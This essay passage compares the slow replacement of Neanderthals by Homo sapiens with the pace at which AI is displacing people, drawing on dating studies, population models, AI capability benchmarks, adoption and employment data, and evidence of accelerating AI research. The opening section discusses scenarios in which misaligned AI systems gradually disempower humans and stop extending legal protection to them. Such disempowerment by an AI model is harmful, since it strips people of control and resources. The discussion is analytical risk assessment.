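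Barnett made a related point in a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He found the word "disempowerment" too vague because it could cover a world in which humans received less than 1 percent of all income but still lived well. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he expects AI systems whose goals differ from ours to seek legal rights and jobs rather than overthrow governments.

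The Neanderthals' decline fits part of this argument. In one reconstruction, they declined because they had slightly fewer surviving children in each generation. If that is right, every one of them could have lived as well as their grandparents, even though the Neanderthals eventually disappeared.

Ian Turner, another reader of the post, asked what humans would have to trade if machines did nearly everything better. He also doubted that people could keep their property if AI systems managed capital more successfully. Suppose, with invented figures, that humans begin with 99 percent of all capital and earn 4 percent a year, while AI systems begin with 1 percent and earn 10 percent. If both reinvest everything, the AI systems will own half after about 82 years, but human wealth will have grown 25-fold by then. This example supports Turner about relative power and Barnett about living standards.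 People would fare worse if they spent their income, or if AI systems drove up the price of land and energy.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge uses the aristocracy to argue against relying on property. He accepts that humans might live well on their capital alone, but he does not expect this to happen by default in a competitive AI economy. Landowners dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution, but owning the main form of wealth did not preserve their position. Their decline was sometimes violent, as in the French Revolution, when many aristocrats lost their estates and some were killed.

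Barnett's argument therefore depends on laws continuing to protect people who can no longer enforce them. Individuals are safe among stronger neighbours partly because those neighbours want the same protection and the state needs taxpayers and workers. AI systems might keep property law because it was useful among themselves, but they would not have to extend it to humans. Turner asked whether chimpanzees could have made laws that kept people out of their forests.

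## How long the hominin replacement took and what anyone could have seen

The claim that nobody could have seen the Neanderthals being replaced depends on two assumptions: that the replacement took thousands of years, and that the loss within any one lifetime was too small to notice. Archaeologists and geneticists have tested the first fairly well in Europe. The second is harder to test because it depends on how many Neanderthals there were, how evenly they declined and how many neighbours each group knew.

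### Dating the overlap

Researchers usually measure the length of the replacement by the overlap, the period when Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* both lived in a given region or continent. Most of the dates come from radiocarbon, a radioactive form of carbon that living things take in. After they die, half of what remains decays every 5,730 years. A bone 42,000 years old has only about 0.6 percent of its radiocarbon left, so if 1 percent of the carbon in the bone came from modern glue or varnish, the bone would seem about 8,000 years too young.

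In 2014 the archaeological scientist Tom Higham and his colleagues published dates from 40 sites between Spain and Russia, obtained with improved methods for removing contamination. They combined the dates in a statistical model that also accounted for the order of the layers at each site. They concluded that the Mousterian, the stone-tool tradition of European Neanderthals, ended by some point between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago, and that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* puts the upper limit of the overlap at about 7,000 years.

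Archaeologists almost never find the first or last member of a population. Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022) allowed for this in their study of France and northern Spain, *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap*. Their method uses the gaps between known finds to estimate how long a population was present before the first find and after the last. If the last few finds are a century apart, the population probably disappeared soon after the latest one, but if they are a thousand years apart, it may have lasted much longer.

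Djakovic and his colleagues used 66 radiocarbon dates to estimate that *Homo sapiens* reached the region about 42,500 years ago. They estimated that the overlap with Neanderthals lasted 1,400 to 2,200 years based on Neanderthal bones, or 2,400 to 2,900 years if Neanderthals also made the Châtelperronian tools found there, as most researchers think, though some dispute it. The team used a newer correction for changes in the atmosphere. The radiocarbon clock seems to have run almost twice as fast as it should between 48,000 and 40,000 years ago, so older corrections had made the replacement look longer than it was.

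The overlap between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* varied greatly by region. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues, 2023) divides Europe into 16 regions and dates the last Neanderthal tools and the first *Homo sapiens* tools in each. On the lower Danube, the two populations overlapped for at least 4,800 years. In a quarter of the regions, including Britain and the Carpathians, Neanderthals disappeared before *Homo sapiens* arrived. The most likely dates for the Carpathians leave a gap of about 2,400 years. Plant growth in these regions was lower and less reliable, so it supported fewer of the animals that both populations hunted.

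Estimates for a single region can also disagree. For Cantabria, on the north coast of Spain, *Chronological reassessment of the Middle to Upper Paleolithic transition* (Marín-Arroyo, Rios-Garaizar and colleagues, 2018) found an overlap of less than 1,000 years. The most likely dates in the 2023 study, which Marín-Arroyo also worked on, imply 2,200 to 2,900 years. Both figures assume that each population made particular kinds of tools, because no clearly identifiable human bones accompany those tools there.

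DNA gives a separate estimate. A child of a Neanderthal and a *Homo sapiens* inherits whole chromosomes from each parent, and the Neanderthal stretches break into shorter pieces with every later generation. Geneticists can use the length of the pieces to work out how many generations ago the mixing happened. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites two recent results, which place most of the mixing between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago or between 49,000 and 45,000 years ago. Part of each range may reflect uncertainty about the date, so the mixing could have lasted a shorter time.

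| What researchers measured | Years | Generations of 27 years |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap across Europe | 2,600 to 5,400 | 96 to 200 |
| Overlap in France and northern Spain | 1,400 to 2,900 | 52 to 107 |
| Overlap on the lower Danube | At least 4,800 | At least 178 |
| Overlap in Cantabria, lowest estimate | Under 1,000 | Under 37 |
| Main period of interbreeding | 4,000 to 7,000 | 148 to 259 |

The replacement was therefore slow compared with a human life almost everywhere researchers have measured it. But an overlap does not show how fast the Neanderthals declined. Their numbers could have held steady for 2,000 years and then collapsed within a century, or they could have been falling long before modern humans arrived.

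### Falling numbers and steady diversity

Two genetic studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether Neanderthals were declining shortly before they disappeared. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) studied mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. They added ten new sequences to 49 published ones and estimated how effective population size changed. Effective population size is the size of an idealised breeding population with the same genetic diversity, and it is usually well below the number of people alive. In a small population, two people are likely to share a recent maternal ancestor, so if many maternal lines meet in the same period when traced back, the population was probably small then.

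The Neanderthals' effective population size fell sharply from about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago, shortly before they disappeared. Their population had also contracted earlier. Twenty of the 22 late Neanderthals with usable sequences belonged to a single maternal line that began to branch about 65,000 years ago, probably in southwestern France. Fotiadou's team think that a severe cold period had confined Neanderthals to a small area and that they later spread from there across Europe again.

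Three months later, *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) reported DNA from 27 Neanderthals from Belgium and France who had lived within about the past 52,500 years. One individual, from the Belgian cave of Goyet, yielded a complete, high-quality genome. It was about as diverse as the genomes of Neanderthals who had lived tens of thousands of years earlier, and it had no long identical stretches, which appear when close relatives have children. Harmful mutations had not accumulated either. The team concluded that genetic deterioration was not the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance.

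Both results could be right because a population can shrink much faster than it loses genetic diversity. In each generation, a population of effective size *N* loses 1/(2*N*) of the diversity in its nuclear DNA, which comes from both parents. The decline that Fotiadou's team found lasted about 93 generations. In that time, a population with an effective size of 1,000 would lose only 4.5 percent of its nuclear diversity, and one of 100 would lose 37 percent. Mitochondrial diversity falls about four times as fast, because only mothers pass on mitochondrial DNA and each person has only one version of it.

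The Goyet individual may also have lived too early to show any effect. Bossoms Mesa and her colleagues put the age at about 45,000 years, just before the decline began. Fotiadou's team cite a radiocarbon date of 43,000 to 42,000 years ago for the same bone, which would be in the middle of the decline. In that case, the slow loss of nuclear diversity would still explain why the genome looks healthy.

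The Belgian Neanderthals may have been unusually well connected, too. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* reports that 24 percent of a Siberian Neanderthal's genome was in stretches inherited from related parents, compared with 14 percent for a late Neanderthal from Croatia and 1 to 6 percent for early *Homo sapiens*. In *Misterul dispariției omului de Neanderthal*, Comănescu (2026) reports that the geneticist Carles Lalueza-Fox, who did not work on the Belgian study, still thinks falling diversity in some populations could have contributed to the extinction.

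The evidence for the decline is weaker than the evidence against widespread inbreeding. Mitochondrial DNA behaves as a single gene, so it can give a misleading picture of a whole population. If researchers sample many closely related people from a few places, their analysis can also show a recent decline that did not happen. A decline over about 2,500 years is plausible, but researchers need more nuclear genomes to support it.

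### How long each cause would take

Very small differences in births and deaths could have produced such a decline. The archaeologist Ezra Zubrow calculated in 1989 that Neanderthals would have disappeared within about 30 generations, or roughly 1,000 years, if their mortality had been only 2 percent higher than that of *Homo sapiens*. Anna Degioanni and her colleagues estimated in 2019 that a 2.7 percent fall in the fertility of women under 20 would have led to extinction within 10,000 years, and an 8 percent fall within 4,000. The archaeologist April Nowell told Live Science that a 1.5 percent drop in infant survival could have led to extinction within 2,000 years. Nobody has records of Neanderthal births to test these calculations against.

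Neanderthals might also have died out without any rival. In 2019 Krist Vaesen and his colleagues simulated populations of up to 5,000 people for 10,000 years. Inbreeding alone was unlikely to eliminate any but the smallest populations. When they also made mates harder to find in sparse populations and added random runs of deaths or single-sex births, populations of every size they tried could disappear. The Belgian genomes weaken the case for inbreeding in western Europe, but they do not rule out bad luck or a shortage of mates.

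Dilution by interbreeding works more slowly. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, imagine small numbers of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly joining Neanderthal groups and having children there. Neither population has any advantage, but the newcomers come from a much larger one, so over 10,000 to 30,000 years the Neanderthals' distinctive DNA almost vanishes. A simplified version of the calculation shows why it takes so long. If newcomers make up a share *m* of the parents in each generation, the Neanderthal share of the group's ancestry after *n* generations is

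*(1 − m)^n*

If 1 percent of parents are newcomers, the Neanderthal share falls to 5 percent after about 8,000 years. If only 0.5 percent are newcomers, it takes about 16,000.

Amadei and colleagues say that their timescale agrees with the archaeology, partly because some mixing had begun 200,000 years ago or more. But their timescale is longer than the overlap in any European region in the table. Their model also implies that late Neanderthals should have carried more and more *Homo sapiens* DNA. Geneticists now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived within the past 50,000 years, but Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor in any of them. Perhaps the children of mixed couples usually grew up among *Homo sapiens*. That would have taken people away from Neanderthal groups without adding *Homo sapiens* DNA to those groups.

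Marco Vidal-Cordasco and two colleagues combined several of these causes in a model published in November 2026. They ran thousands of simulations in which bands of both populations grew, moved and sometimes died out as the climate changed. Neanderthals survived in 98 percent of the simulations in which *Homo sapiens* remained few, even when conditions became severe. According to Infobae's *La expansión del Homo sapiens determinó la desaparición del neandertal* (2026), *Homo sapiens* could reach population densities about 25 percent higher than the Neanderthals'. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, the arrival of *Homo sapiens* made Neanderthal extinction more likely even if *Homo sapiens* had no built-in advantage.

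In this model, cold periods emptied some regions of Neanderthals. After earlier cold periods, Neanderthals had returned when the climate improved, but now *Homo sapiens* was often living there. The remaining Neanderthal bands became cut off from one another and could no longer rely on outside help to recover from a bad year. A Russian news report, *Вымирание неандертальцев*, gives the extinction risk for Neanderthals with low birth rates as 16 percent if they were highly mobile and 98.2 percent if they were isolated. The report's figures need some caution, because it also puts the density advantage of *Homo sapiens* at 35 percent instead of 25.

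These causes would have looked different to the people affected. Interbreeding would have brought a band new relatives. But if strangers had settled in a valley where the band's grandparents used to hunt, the band could have seen who was keeping it out. People would therefore have had more chance of noticing the changes described by the connectivity model than a small difference in fertility, although the model also describes a loss spread over many generations.

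### One band in a lifetime

A simple calculation shows how much of the decline one person might have seen. Suppose 10,000 Neanderthals dwindled to 10 in 2,500 years, about the length of the decline in Fotiadou's data. If they declined at a constant yearly rate *r*, then

*10,000 × (1 − r)^2,500 = 10*

and *r* is 0.28 percent. In a band of 35 people, deaths would exceed births by one about every ten years. Each couple would raise an average of 1.86 children to adulthood, when two would have kept the population steady. Over the 30 years of an adult life, the whole population would fall by 8 percent.

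Neanderthals could not have measured a fall of 8 percent across Europe, but they might have noticed when a neighbouring band disappeared. *Why Did the Neanderthals Disappear?* (St-Cyr-Leroux, 2026) describes a study that used records of more recent hunter-gatherers to estimate that a typical prehistoric group had 25 to 50 members and used about 2,500 square kilometres in a year. At that size, 10,000 Neanderthals would have formed 200 to 400 bands. Someone who knew ten neighbouring bands would have known of people across an area a little smaller than Belgium.

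If bands stayed the same size until they vanished, this person would see 0.8 of the ten disappear in 30 years, or about one. There would also be a 44 percent chance of seeing none disappear. The result depends heavily on how long the decline took:

| Time for 10,000 people to fall to 10 | Loss per year | Loss in 30 years | Bands lost out of ten | Chance of seeing at least one vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
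| 100 years | 6.7% | 87% | 8.7 | Almost certain |
| 500 years | 1.4% | 34% | 3.4 | 98% |
| 1,000 years | 0.69% | 19% | 1.9 | 87% |
| 2,500 years | 0.28% | 8% | 0.8 | 56% |
| 5,000 years | 0.14% | 4% | 0.4 | 34% |
| 10,000 years | 0.07% | 2% | 0.2 | 19% |

The starting population matters much less. Estimates of the number of Neanderthals range from about 5,000 to 150,000 in the genetic and demographic studies that Shao and colleagues compare. A population anywhere in that range that fell to 10 over 2,500 years would have shrunk by 7 to 11 percent every 30 years.

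Even someone who saw a band vanish might not have recognised it as part of a decline. The calculation assumes that no new bands formed, but hunter-gatherer bands split, merge and move even when the total population is stable. If two of every ten bands normally broke up in 30 years and two new ones replaced them, a declining population might still lose two but gain only one. To detect the decline, people would have to notice that one fewer band had formed than usual. A band that moved away would also look much like one that had died out.

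The steady rate is also unrealistic, especially towards the end. In the example, the population falls to about 316 after 1,250 years, or nine bands on the whole continent, and then takes another 1,250 years to fall to 10. A population that small would probably have died out much sooner. One harsh winter could kill a whole band, and people in the remaining bands would struggle to find partners. If the population instead took 2,500 years to fall to 300 and then collapsed quickly, people would have seen a loss of only 4 percent in 30 years for most of that time, though the last few generations would have seen far more.

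A sudden change in climate could also have concentrated the losses. In the main run of Shao's model of Spain and Portugal, a shift to colder conditions cut the Neanderthal population from about 1,000 to 600. If such a fall took a century, the population would shrink by about 14 percent in 30 years. Someone with ten neighbouring bands might see one or two disappear.

### Sudden changes in one place

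At Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter in the Rhône valley in southern France, *Homo sapiens* may have followed Neanderthals almost at once. Archaeologists found a child's tooth, which they attribute to *Homo sapiens*, in a layer between 51,000 and 58,000 years old. The stone tools in the same layer are unlike any that Neanderthals made there, and the layers below and above contain Neanderthal remains. Smoke from each stay left a thin film of soot on the walls, which minerals then covered, so pieces of the wall preserve the sequence of visits. The soot suggests that no more than about a year passed between the Neanderthals' last fire before the newcomers arrived and the newcomers' first.

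A Neanderthal band returning to its shelter could hardly have missed the strangers living there. But the newcomers stayed only briefly, and then Neanderthals used the shelter again. Anyone who lived through this might reasonably have concluded that the strangers had failed. Djakovic and colleagues want further evidence before accepting that *Homo sapiens* was in France so early, and they point out that no other trace of the species appears there for at least the next 12,000 years.

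The early *Homo sapiens* groups who reached Europe between about 47,000 and 44,000 years ago also seem to have left no descendants among present-day Europeans. So for thousands of years groups of both populations appeared and disappeared, and people living then had no way to know which would last.

Some early *Homo sapiens* met Neanderthals. Geneticists have studied 13 people who lived in Europe and Asia more than 40,000 years ago, and all had Neanderthal ancestry. Four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor four to ten generations earlier, or about 110 to 270 years. In those families, someone had lived with a Neanderthal partner or parent, and later generations might have heard about it.

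Some violence would also have been obvious to anyone nearby. At Goyet, somebody butchered and probably ate a group of Neanderthals, mostly women, along with a child and a newborn. They were not closely related, and chemical traces in their bones suggest that they came from elsewhere. Nobody knows whether the killers were Neanderthals or *Homo sapiens*. An attack like this could have destroyed a band within a day and still been unrelated to the wider replacement.

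In other places the two populations may never have met. *Climate driven model explores Neanderthal and modern human overlap in Iberia* (Schreiber 2025) reports that they did not overlap enough to interact in most of the simulations of Spain and Portugal by Shao's team. In the bleakest scenario, Neanderthals survived only in small coastal refuges, with about 100 people in total, and they died out in 10 percent of the runs. Where Neanderthals disappeared first, they had no rival to notice, and the first *Homo sapiens* would have found the land empty.

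Schreiber adds that the populations mixed in about 1 percent of the simulations, but this seems to misread the paper, where 1 percent is the probability of mixing that the researchers put into the model. They also stress that nobody has found evidence of interbreeding in the region, so the simulations show what could have happened there, not how often it did.

### Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*

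Almost everything known about the speed of replacement comes from Europe. The Denisovan record is much thinner than the Neanderthal one. Fotiadou's team could find reasonably complete mitochondrial sequences for only 17 Denisovans, compared with 63 Neanderthals, and only nine of the 17 were complete enough to use. People in Oceania today have Denisovan ancestry, so modern humans must have met Denisovans, but this does not show how long the two lived near each other in any one place.

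Researchers know even less about *Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. Its youngest known bones are about 60,000 years old, and the stone tools it probably made date to as recently as about 50,000 years ago. No one has recovered its DNA or knows whether it ever met *Homo sapiens*. An island population could have disappeared much faster than one spread across Europe, because it had nowhere to retreat to and no neighbours to replace its losses. The slow replacement of the Neanderthals may therefore not be typical of other hominins.

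### What the last Neanderthals could have known

Live Science describes small groups of Neanderthals making tools and eating birds and mushrooms in southern Spain about 37,000 years ago, and says they "likely never realized they were among the last of their kind". The date is doubtful because other researchers have questioned the evidence that Neanderthals survived so late in the region. The claim about what they knew is plausible, but the archaeological record cannot confirm it.

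To realise that they were among the last, the remaining Neanderthals would have needed to know that Neanderthals had once lived as far away as Siberia and that almost all of them had gone. They would also have had to think of Neanderthals as one people, distinct from the *Homo sapiens* with whom some of them had children. A band that knew only the next few valleys could not have learned this. Stories might have preserved the memory of vanished neighbours, but a story that lasted two centuries would have covered only a small part of the decline.

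Neanderthals could have known that they were in trouble. If the population had become too thin to provide partners, parents would have worried about whom their children would marry. People who found nobody at an old meeting place would have wondered what had happened. Neanderthals survived harsh climates for hundreds of thousands of years by paying attention to such things, and there is no reason to think they missed them.

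Isolation would have made these signs harder to understand. The simulations suggest that isolated bands were the most likely to die out, but they also had the fewest neighbours whose disappearance might have warned them. Well-connected bands could see more of the decline and were in less immediate danger. A group on the lower Danube might have known *Homo sapiens* for generations without seeing any sign that they would replace it, while another might have lost its hunting grounds within a year.

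No one could therefore have seen the replacement as a trend across a continent, though a band might have seen it happening locally. Bands could have responded by moving, fighting, joining another group or taking in strangers. They could have done any of these without knowing that Neanderthals were disappearing everywhere, and any of them might have saved a band for a while. Stopping the wider decline would have required many bands to compare what they had seen over several lifetimes, so the Neanderthals probably failed the response condition at its first stage, before they could make any decision together.

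## How fast AI is displacing people, by different measures

Archaeologists describe the replacement of Neanderthals in terms of people and territory, but most evidence that AI moves fast consists of test scores. These scores measure what AI systems can do, not how far they have displaced people. The closer equivalent of lost territory is the share of work, decisions and resources that passes from people to AI systems. Researchers have measured that share much less often than test scores, and it has generally changed more slowly.

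### What AI can do in tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of capability. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers find it by fitting a curve to the results, which one can write as

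*p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. On the larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, and later estimates are closer to four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, put the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

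METR warns that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains why in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR has few very long tasks and has had to guess how long a person would need for many of them. The best models also complete nearly all the tasks, so the results no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

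Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, either. William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take humans two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. A model could therefore go from three minutes to thirty much more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of the rise in the horizon since GPT-4 was within this easier range.

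An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, because they start each task without the background knowledge an employee would have. The tasks have clear success criteria that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to score.

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The research group Epoch AI scored GPT-4 at 125.8 and, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. It has recently estimated the trend at 14 or 15 points a year. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 percent success. By that rule, 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months. The agreement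 between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule of thumb comes from the same models and both measures depend heavily on tasks that computers can score.

METR tried to get beyond such tasks in November. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

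### How much work has passed to AI

AI use has spread widely but not deeply. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, according to a paper by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cited in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. A firm counts as a user even if it only uses AI to draft a few emails.

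The change is much faster inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. At OpenAI, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

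Displacement would be easiest to recognise in jobs. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have followed employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. In August 2026 they reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in those occupations was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement" because the gap is specific to the young. If companies are replacing beginners with AI, they seem to be doing it mainly by not hiring them.

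The rival explanation is that the gap has little to do with AI, and that young programmers would have suffered anyway. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had recruited heavily during the pandemic stopped hiring just as ChatGPT appeared. In their original study, the Stanford economists compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of a bad year for the whole firm but not the effect of firms cutting their most junior posts first, as they often do in a downturn. The gap is consistent with early displacement by AI but does not establish it.

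| Measure | First value | Latest value | Time between | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) | 3 years | METR |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 3.5 years | Epoch AI |
| Research tasks of two to four hours that agents complete unaided at OpenAI | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | 7 months | OpenAI |
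| Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | 6 months | Anthropic |
| US firms using AI | 18% | 22% (reported August 2026) | 8 months | US Census Bureau |
| Employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs | None (late 2022, the baseline) | 19% (reported August 2026) | Nearly 4 years | Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen |

AI companies measured the two fastest-moving shares on their own work, which is the kind where AI is most useful. Nobody outside these companies can repeat the measurements.

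### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will transform the economy "on the timescale of decades". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They criticize both hopeful and fearful forecasts for treating AI as "akin to a separate species", a phrase the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes. If they are right, the history of electricity is a better guide to the speed of displacement than the fate of the Neanderthals.

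*AI as Normal Technology* divides the development and spread of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use the products, and organisations and laws then change to suit them. Its examples of the stages are language models, an AI code editor built on them, individuals using the editor to create simple apps, and software made to fit each person. Progress in the early stages depends on what people learn in the later ones, so a laboratory cannot speed through all four alone.

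Second Thoughts contrasts AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player after a few hours of training, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers had to test each version on real roads. Skipping real-world testing can be risky. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

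Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that technologies now spread faster. Generative AI reached 40 percent of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. But computers were expensive, whereas chatbots can be free, and most people who had tried generative AI used it for very little of their work. This part of their case still fits the Census figures, but their evidence that models lag behind professionals in real work dates from early 2025, before the models that now complete a third of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks.

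In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that forecasters go wrong by confusing processes that run at different speeds. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. After that, improvements may arrive every six months. Hype grows faster still and can disappear just as fast. Large-scale deployment takes 20 years or more even for software, which costs almost nothing to copy, because businesses wait to see how it works for others or do not want to change their habits. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of large-scale use.

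Brooks saw a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich in 1987. He rode in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis in 2012, and Waymo's licensed fleet in San Francisco is still tiny compared with the number of cars in the city. When a reader suggested that new technologies were taking less time to spread, Brooks replied that everyone in his examples had also believed that "this time is different". That is a fair warning about enthusiasm, but testing the reader's suggestion would require measuring how long past technologies took to spread, and Brooks gives only a handful of examples.

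Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, explains why transitions are slow. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to power ships and trains, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries later. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth instead of turning a shaft, burned too much coal and weighed too much to move itself. Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories, because owners had to redesign the whole building around many small motors instead of one large engine.

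Railways at first increased the demand for horses, because goods still had to travel from the station to the door. The number of horses and mules on American farms kept rising until about the First World War, then fell by nearly 90 percent in the four decades to 1960, once tractors and lorries could do the remaining work. Stable employment is therefore weak evidence that a technology will not displace workers later, since it may mean that people are still needed for the tasks the machine cannot do.

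### The reply that AI can install itself

In each of these cases, people had to improve the invention, redesign the workplace and learn to use it. Crawford's critics argue that a sufficiently capable AI system could do that work itself. One compared it to an educated immigrant, who can look for useful work without being told and doesn't need the employer to redesign the office. Another distinguished between AI as a complement, which makes workers more productive, and AI as a substitute, which replaces them. Artists may take decades to learn to use a new tool, but their clients can stop hiring them overnight. This critic had been getting prices from artists for decorative initials for a website, and stopped looking the evening an image generator became good enough.

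*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. It grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first", but says a gradual start would not show that AI is like past technologies.

These replies are persuasive about work that is received and delivered as digital files, when a bad result does little harm, but less so about work in a hospital or a court, where someone has to answer for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution about such mistakes to keep people in charge. They have the most trouble answering the objection, described by Kulveit and colleagues, that competition creates pressure to drop human checks.

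Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This measures resources, but the money goes to companies that people own, and the companies spend much of it on computing power.

### Evidence from inside the laboratories

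If AI speeds up AI research, past technologies may be a poor guide to what comes next. METR investigated this at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

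METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that AI accounts for 80 percent of it. METR also saw no obstacle that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation and it has little confidence in this finding.

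In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, and that one co-author received and declined a job offer from the company during the project. METR takes no money from AI companies.

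The published numbers have other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report on a small news site, the acceleration falls from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from all developers. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's gain to catching up with the leading companies. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

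Publicly released models do not show a doubling either. The best score on the Epoch index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the existing trend. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, answers that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. If he is right about the unreleased models, the public evidence will lag behind the real pace.

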